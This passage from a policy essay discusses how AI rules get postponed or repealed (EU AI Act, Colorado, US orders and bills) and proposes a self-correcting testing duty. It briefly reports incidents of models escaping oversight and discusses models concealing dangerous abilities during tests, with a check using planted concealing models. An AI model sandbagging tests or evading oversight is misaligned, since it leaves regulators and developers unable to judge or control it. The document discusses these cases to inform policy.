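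Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that had prepared for 2026 did lose something, but the size of the loss is unknown because the Commission's estimate leaves out what they had already spent. Some of them may have welcomed the delay, since over half of the early volunteers in the Commission's survey named late standards as a problem. Much of their work will also still be useful if the duties start in 2027, and Cooley advises clients not to "stand down on compliance planning."

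Missing standards can make it sensible for a company to delay preparing for a rule, even if it expects to comply eventually, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose preparing on time costs €100,000 and preparing in a rush costs €150,000. If the deadline is postponed by 16 months, a company that waited saves about €10,000 in interest at 8% a year. If it isn't, the company loses €50,000. It should therefore wait only if it thinks a delay is at least 83% likely. But if new standards would force early movers to redo €40,000 of work, waiting saves €50,000 when the deadline is postponed, and a 50% chance of delay is enough to justify it.

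Finishing the standards is therefore the best way to make the new dates credible. Under the preamble, the Commission should have support ready in time to avoid further delays, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. Companies have also seen the EU postpone its deforestation law twice.

Schrepel objects to any pause that leaves the Act's design unchanged. When Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause, Schrepel responded that "pauses do not solve design flaws, they expose them". He again proposes set thresholds that would trigger a revision, here for reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs. He is right that postponing deadlines doesn't help the EU notice when a rule is failing. But late standards and missing authorities caused this delay, and a law that changed more often would need new standards more often. A trigger based on compliance costs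 would also need far better data than the Commission had.

### Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. These duties were due to start in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but asked legislators to revise it before then, because he worried about its effect on technology companies and different rules in every state.

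An attempt to revise the law failed in May 2025. That August, Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and legislators tried again. They could not agree on how developers and users should share responsibility, so they postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law, as CBS News reported, so the original duties never applied.

Expected costs were the main reason for these changes. Federal pressure may have contributed, because President Trump criticised Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order against state AI rules. A change of government in Colorado can't explain the changes, since the same governor and party were in power throughout. Evidence of how the law worked can't explain them either, because the law never took effect.

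The postponement gave legislators time to write a replacement, but it left companies preparing for duties that might never take effect. A company that was ready for February 2026 had to wait until June and then prepare again for a different law.

### The revoked executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports, but never finished it.

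President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Trump had promised the revocation during the campaign, arguing that the order hindered innovation. The reversal followed from the change of government, not from any new finding about the reporting duty.

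The revocation was quick because a president can withdraw an executive order without Congress. Companies could foresee this, so they had little reason to make long-term plans around the order. But parts of the policy survived. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies use AI, but still required agencies to test high-impact systems before use and assess their effects. The EU likewise repealed its 2009 renewable energy law but kept some of its content.

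### The withdrawn chip export rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published its last large AI rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. The administration wanted to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries.

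Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised to publish a formal repeal and a replacement later. An order not to enforce a rule is closer to a waiver than a repeal, because the text remains in law until it is formally repealed. Older restrictions on chip sales to China stayed in place.

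A change of government made this withdrawal possible too, but objections from chip makers and foreign governments also mattered. The new administration revoked the executive order in a day but kept the rule for almost four months before announcing its withdrawal.

### Sorting the corrections

| Rule | Type of correction | Reversal? | Had it applied? | Main driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
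| AI Act's 2021 design | Redrafting before adoption | No rule yet | No | A new technology |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Postponement, with a waiver for older systems | No | No | Late standards and authorities |
| AI Act's literacy duty | Partial repeal | Yes, in part | Yes | Cost |
| AI Act's duties for machinery | Waiver, with matching duties elsewhere | No | No | Overlapping laws |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponement, then repeal and replacement | Yes | No | Expected cost |
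| 2023 executive order | Repeal | Yes | Yes | Change of government |
| Chip export rule | Non-enforcement, with a promised repeal | Yes, once repealed | No | Change of government, industry and foreign objections |

Nobody had shown that any of these rules was counterproductive, and for most of them it would have been impossible, because officials changed them before companies had to comply. The case that palm diesel was harmful, by contrast, was based on years of data on crops, prices and land.

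The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so companies had some experience with it. In the Commission's survey, 54% of companies reported extra costs because they were unsure what the duty required. The Commission concluded that the duty did not achieve its objective, which would make it ineffective but not counterproductive. The survey does not establish even that, since companies' costs don't show whether their staff learned anything. The main objection to the executive order was also about cost, but its reporting duty would have been counterproductive only if it made AI less safe.

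Critics of the chip export rule came closest to claiming that a rule defeated its own purpose. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued that countries facing a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers, weakening the American lead that the rule was meant to protect. This could happen only if Chinese companies had enough chips to sell. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's head of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to buyers in China. Nvidia's argument may have been stronger for later years, when Huawei could make more, but the department withdrew the rule before the argument could be tested.

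## How far the biofuel lesson carries over to AI

The history of biofuel seems to suggest a simple policy for AI, which is to wait. The argument is:

1. Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early know too little to choose good rules.
2. Wrong rules become locked in.
3. Waiting costs little, because lawmakers can still act once they know more.
4. They should therefore regulate late.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, has proposed a "learning period moratorium" on new AI mandates. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a related provision, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

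### What lawmakers would learn by waiting

Early AI rules often rest on poor knowledge. An article in Lawfare gives the example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want AI companions to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether this helps, and people who see constant reminders may start to ignore important ones. The article adds that many state AI laws do too little to collect data on their effects.

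But we learn from waiting only if somebody collects the evidence. Researchers could use crop prices and satellite images to study biofuel's effect on forests without the industry's help, but much of the evidence about advanced AI is held by the companies that build it. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI safety groups complained that neither lawmakers nor the public has meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do.

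In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to let the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lawmakers know this only because one company agreed to be assessed. Their limited knowledge is therefore a good reason to delay rules that prescribe a technique, but not to delay reporting and testing requirements, which produce the knowledge they lack.

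### What waiting costs

People who want to wait mostly argue that acting early does economic harm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he expects to reject such limits. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut consumers' benefit from that market by about a third.

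These drawbacks are real, but waiting can also do harm. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI is advancing so fast that companies must slow down to give risk prevention time to catch up. The groups that wrote to the Senate cite incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. Anthropic would gain from looking responsible, and many of the groups exist to campaign on AI, but the incidents are evidence that delay is already doing harm.

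A long moratorium could also become locked in. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would itself be an early rule, based on the same limited knowledge. Companies would build products that depend on it and would probably lobby to renew it.

### Who pays for the rule

The main difference between biofuel mandates and AI rules is who pays. A biofuel mandate makes fuel companies buy a product, and its producers use some of the income to defend the mandate. Most AI duties make a few companies pay for tests and paperwork, and the people who benefit rarely notice a harm that did not happen. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used "client politics" for policies that benefit a few at the expense of many, and "entrepreneurial politics" for the reverse. Laws of the second kind often need a scandal or a skilled advocate to pass, and the companies that pay can keep working to weaken them after the public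 loses interest.

This suggests that governments are more likely to weaken an AI duty without good reason than to keep a bad one too long. The recent postponements and withdrawals are consistent with this, since officials made them before anyone had shown that the rules did harm. But they are weak evidence of how often governments weaken duties without good reason, because a list of rules that were changed leaves out the rules that were kept.

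A burdensome rule can also last for decades. Since 1970, American law has required agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal projects before approving them. *Automated Compliance* cites a 2014 estimate that the average full study took 1,675 days. The law has survived partly because people who oppose a project can use it to challenge the project in court. An AI law that let rivals or campaigners block a model's release in court could gain similar defenders.

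### Who might defend a bad AI rule

Large AI companies might defend a bad rule because they can afford it more easily than smaller ones. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An exemption like this protects small companies, but it also exempts those with dangerous models.

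A leading company may also prefer a weak law to a strict one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and could prevent stronger rules later. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slower race would tend to preserve the leader's position, which is a reason to let somebody else set the terms, even if the proposal is right.

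Private auditors are the closest counterpart to the owners of ethanol plants, because they would lose income if lawmakers dropped the duty, even if the tests had stopped being useful. A market for their services is already forming. The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, welcomed a July 2026 bill that relied on independent verifiers, but he also warned against "freezing" rules in place. Supporters of this market therefore don't necessarily want fixed tests.

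The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five leading developers. Government testing would also avoid creating an industry with a stake in keeping the testing duty. But an agency can also have a reason to keep a programme, because its budget and staff depend on it. Standards bodies also make rules harder to change, because companies that have certified products under one standard have a reason to resist a better one that would make them start again.

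### The cost of two mistakes

Suppose that a duty to test AI models costs companies $200 million a year. If the duty is needed, it prevents $1 billion of harm a year on top of covering its own cost. Lawmakers can keep it when it is needless or remove it when it is needed. They should keep it if

**chance that it is needed > cost of wrongly keeping it ÷ (cost of wrongly keeping it + cost of wrongly removing it)**

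The answer depends on how long each mistake lasts and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| Assumptions | Cost of wrongly keeping, $ billion | Cost of wrongly removing, $ billion | Keep the duty if the chance it is needed exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either mistake lasts 3 years | 0.6 | 3 | 17% |
| A needless duty lasts 9 years; lawmakers restore a needed one after 1 year | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
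| The same, but removing a needed duty adds a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | 1.8 | 11 | 14% |
| The same, but keeping a needless duty also adds a 0.1% yearly chance of such a loss | 10.8 | 11 | 50% |

The biofuel lesson looks strong if a mistaken duty would stay in force for nine years, as long as Congress took to drop the oxygen requirement after the Santa Monica well closures. Lawmakers should then remove the duty even if it is somewhat more likely than not to be needed. This works only because they can restore a needed duty after a year, which stops the harm from removing it.

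A small chance of irreversible harm changes the preferred default to keeping the duty, even if it is probably needless, because restoring it after a disaster would not undo the harm. But the 1% is the risk that testing removes, not the whole risk from AI. If testing removed only a tenth of that, the duty would have to be at least 47% likely to be needed to be worth keeping, instead of 14%.

The last row represents Sacks's worry about China. If a needless duty could make the United States lose its lead for good, that loss is irreversible too, and the case for keeping the duty becomes much weaker. Anyone who appeals to irreversible harm therefore has to estimate it for both mistakes. A testing duty that takes days and applies to a handful of companies seems unlikely to decide a race between countries, but one that keeps companies queuing for several months might.

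### Corrections in years, capabilities in months

EU lawmakers put off the question of land clearing in 2009 and took six years to cap crop fuels. AI changes much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the big AI companies' software.

Delay is especially damaging to a compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold meant to cover every model with that ability will be 64 times too high after six years, or 4,096 times too high if the halving takes only six months.

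Faster progress can also make a needless duty cheaper to meet. *Automated Compliance* compares AI with the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule on power station emissions. Complying with that rule turned out to be much cheaper than officials had estimated because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. AI could likewise make testing and reporting cheaper, but a compulsory two-week wait becomes a greater burden as AI does more research in two weeks.

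Congress can at least draft quickly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that sponsors introduced the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, only seven weeks after the draft. They also narrowed its override of state laws, which critics had disliked. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. By December a revised version let stronger state laws stand. But lawmakers made all these corrections before anything became law.

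### The proposals before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three main bills of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a fourth approach, which rejects a general pause but proposes laws to slow AI development. Parekh (2026) summarises its terms in *AI*.

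| Proposal | Who tests | What the government can stop | How the requirements can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Releases that seem unacceptably dangerous | The government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Any release without approval | Each new model needs a fresh decision |
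| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Dangerous models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Amodei's plan | Government or licensed third parties | Releases and training | An agency applies capability thresholds |

Hashim and colleagues mention no sunset or review clause in any of the three bills, though their comparison is short. The adjustment terms they describe depend mainly on officials' judgement. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, could make companies state limits on capability growth and keep to them. It could tighten those limits as AI improved, without asking Congress, but it could also loosen them after a change of government, so companies and the public would have little assurance about future policy. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive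 decisions. This would make the policy more credible, provided the law also specified what evidence the agency must consider.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the computation needed for an ability halves every six months, it would fall to an eighth in that time. The bill partly makes up for this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

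The bills and Amodei's plan would also let states correct some federal mistakes. Because federal law would be a minimum, a state could strengthen a duty that Congress had set too low, much as France and Germany stopped supporting palm fuel years before the EU deadline. But no state could relax a federal duty that was too strict.

Amodei's plan would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. The new model can still be used for safety and security research during the wait, as Parekh explains. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, as Häggström supposes for illustration,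 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January 2027, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay resembles a trigger because its end depends on a condition as well as a date. But because Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition, and no law stops it from changing its mind, a voluntary step like this is the easiest kind of rule to correct and also the least credible to outsiders.

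### A testing duty with correction built in

A federal duty to test models above a compute threshold could combine the parts that worked best elsewhere. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Part | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Keep models from helping untrained people make pathogens, carrying out major cyberattacks or escaping their developers' control |
| Coverage | Every model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
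| Metric | Whether a model shows one of these abilities in tests that a technical body chooses |
| Data duty | Developers report computation, test results, incidents and costs; CAISI also tests half of the models between a tenth of the threshold and the threshold |
| Trigger for the threshold | One dangerous model below the threshold lowers it to that model's level; 20 harmless models in a row, each within twice the threshold, double it |
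| Trigger for the tests | The tests stop counting if they miss at least 3 of 10 models known to be dangerous |
| Who may act | CAISI, after a scientific panel confirms the finding; if CAISI does nothing for 30 days, the change happens anyway |
| Limits on veto | Congress can overturn one change at a time, and CAISI may try again |
| Notice | 90 days, but none for a model that has itself shown a dangerous ability |
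| Fallback | Developers may release new models only to vetted users, under monitoring, until better tests are ready |

Developers would file their reports in machine-readable form, as Schrepel recommends in The Regulatory Review, so that officials could compare them quickly.

The triggers differ by direction because missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake. Even 20 harmless models in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 14% of such models are dangerous. Doubling the threshold on that evidence is acceptable only because CAISI would keep testing half of the newly exempted models.

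Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress and the president can overturn an agency's rule, and the agency then may not issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. A single veto could therefore prevent changes to the threshold for years, so the testing law would have to exempt threshold changes from the restriction on similar rules.

The duty has no end date. If no model failed a test for several years, that could be because developers were fixing dangerous models before submitting them, so the lack of failures alone would not show that lawmakers could safely let the duty expire.

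### When the threshold is wrong

Suppose that better algorithms let three developers build models that can help make a pathogen, using only 2 × 10^25 operations each. If CAISI tests a sample of half the models in that range, and each test reveals the ability 90% of the time, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one of the three. Testing only a quarter would lower that chance to 53%.

Once the panel confirms the finding, the developer must restrict that model at once. After 90 days, the threshold falls to 2 × 10^25, which also covers the other two models. This process is far faster than passing new legislation, but it can't recall a model whose weights the developer has already published, so the reporting duty should apply before release.

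LawAI, a legal research group, defends computation thresholds by comparing them with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is somewhat arbitrary but gives drivers the number they need. The comparison justifies setting a first threshold, but not leaving it unchanged, because training a model with a fixed amount of computation probably gets more dangerous every year, unlike driving at 65.

### When the tests stop being informative

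AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a low score may mean that a model has hidden an ability. To check for this, researchers can give ten models a dangerous ability, train them to conceal it and mix them in with the models under test. Missing three or more of the ten sets off the trigger. If the tests miss 10% of such models on average, there is a 7% chance of setting it off by accident, compared with a 95% chance of setting it off if they miss half.

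The fallback then applies. Developers can still sell to vetted users, so it is not a ban. They lose money while it lasts, which gives them a reason to help develop better tests but might also lead them to rush out weak ones. The new tests must therefore pass the check with different planted models.

The design is less reliable when models hide their abilities than when a threshold is wrong. A new model may hide its abilities in a way that none of the planted models do, and the tests would then pass the check despite missing those abilities. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei both propose placing evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would provide separate evidence, because they could see how developers trained a model and how it behaves in everyday use.

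### When companies lobby for repeal

Congress can repeal a law however it is designed, but if the law has no end date, companies can't get rid of it just by blocking a renewal. The published cost data would also let lawmakers check complaints about the burden, which the European Commission could hardly do because its survey got few answers.

Opponents may find it easier to weaken CAISI than to repeal the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If Congress cut CAISI's budget, models would wait longer for tests, and companies could cite the delays as a reason for repeal. Charging developers fees would make the budget less vulnerable. If CAISI missed a deadline, a licensed private tester could take over at CAISI's expense. Clearing the model automatically would be worse, because it would reward opponents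 for underfunding the agency.

The duty would also need organised supporters. The groups behind the September letter include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which have campaigned on many other issues. Neither earns money from AI tests, so they could defend the goal without a financial reason to defend a particular test.

If Congress repealed the duty anyway, state laws could still require tests, as long as the repeal did not override them. Companies could also still be liable for harm. Amodei argues that complying with AI law should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, so even if it were certain to be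 held liable, it would have too little reason to prevent such a loss.
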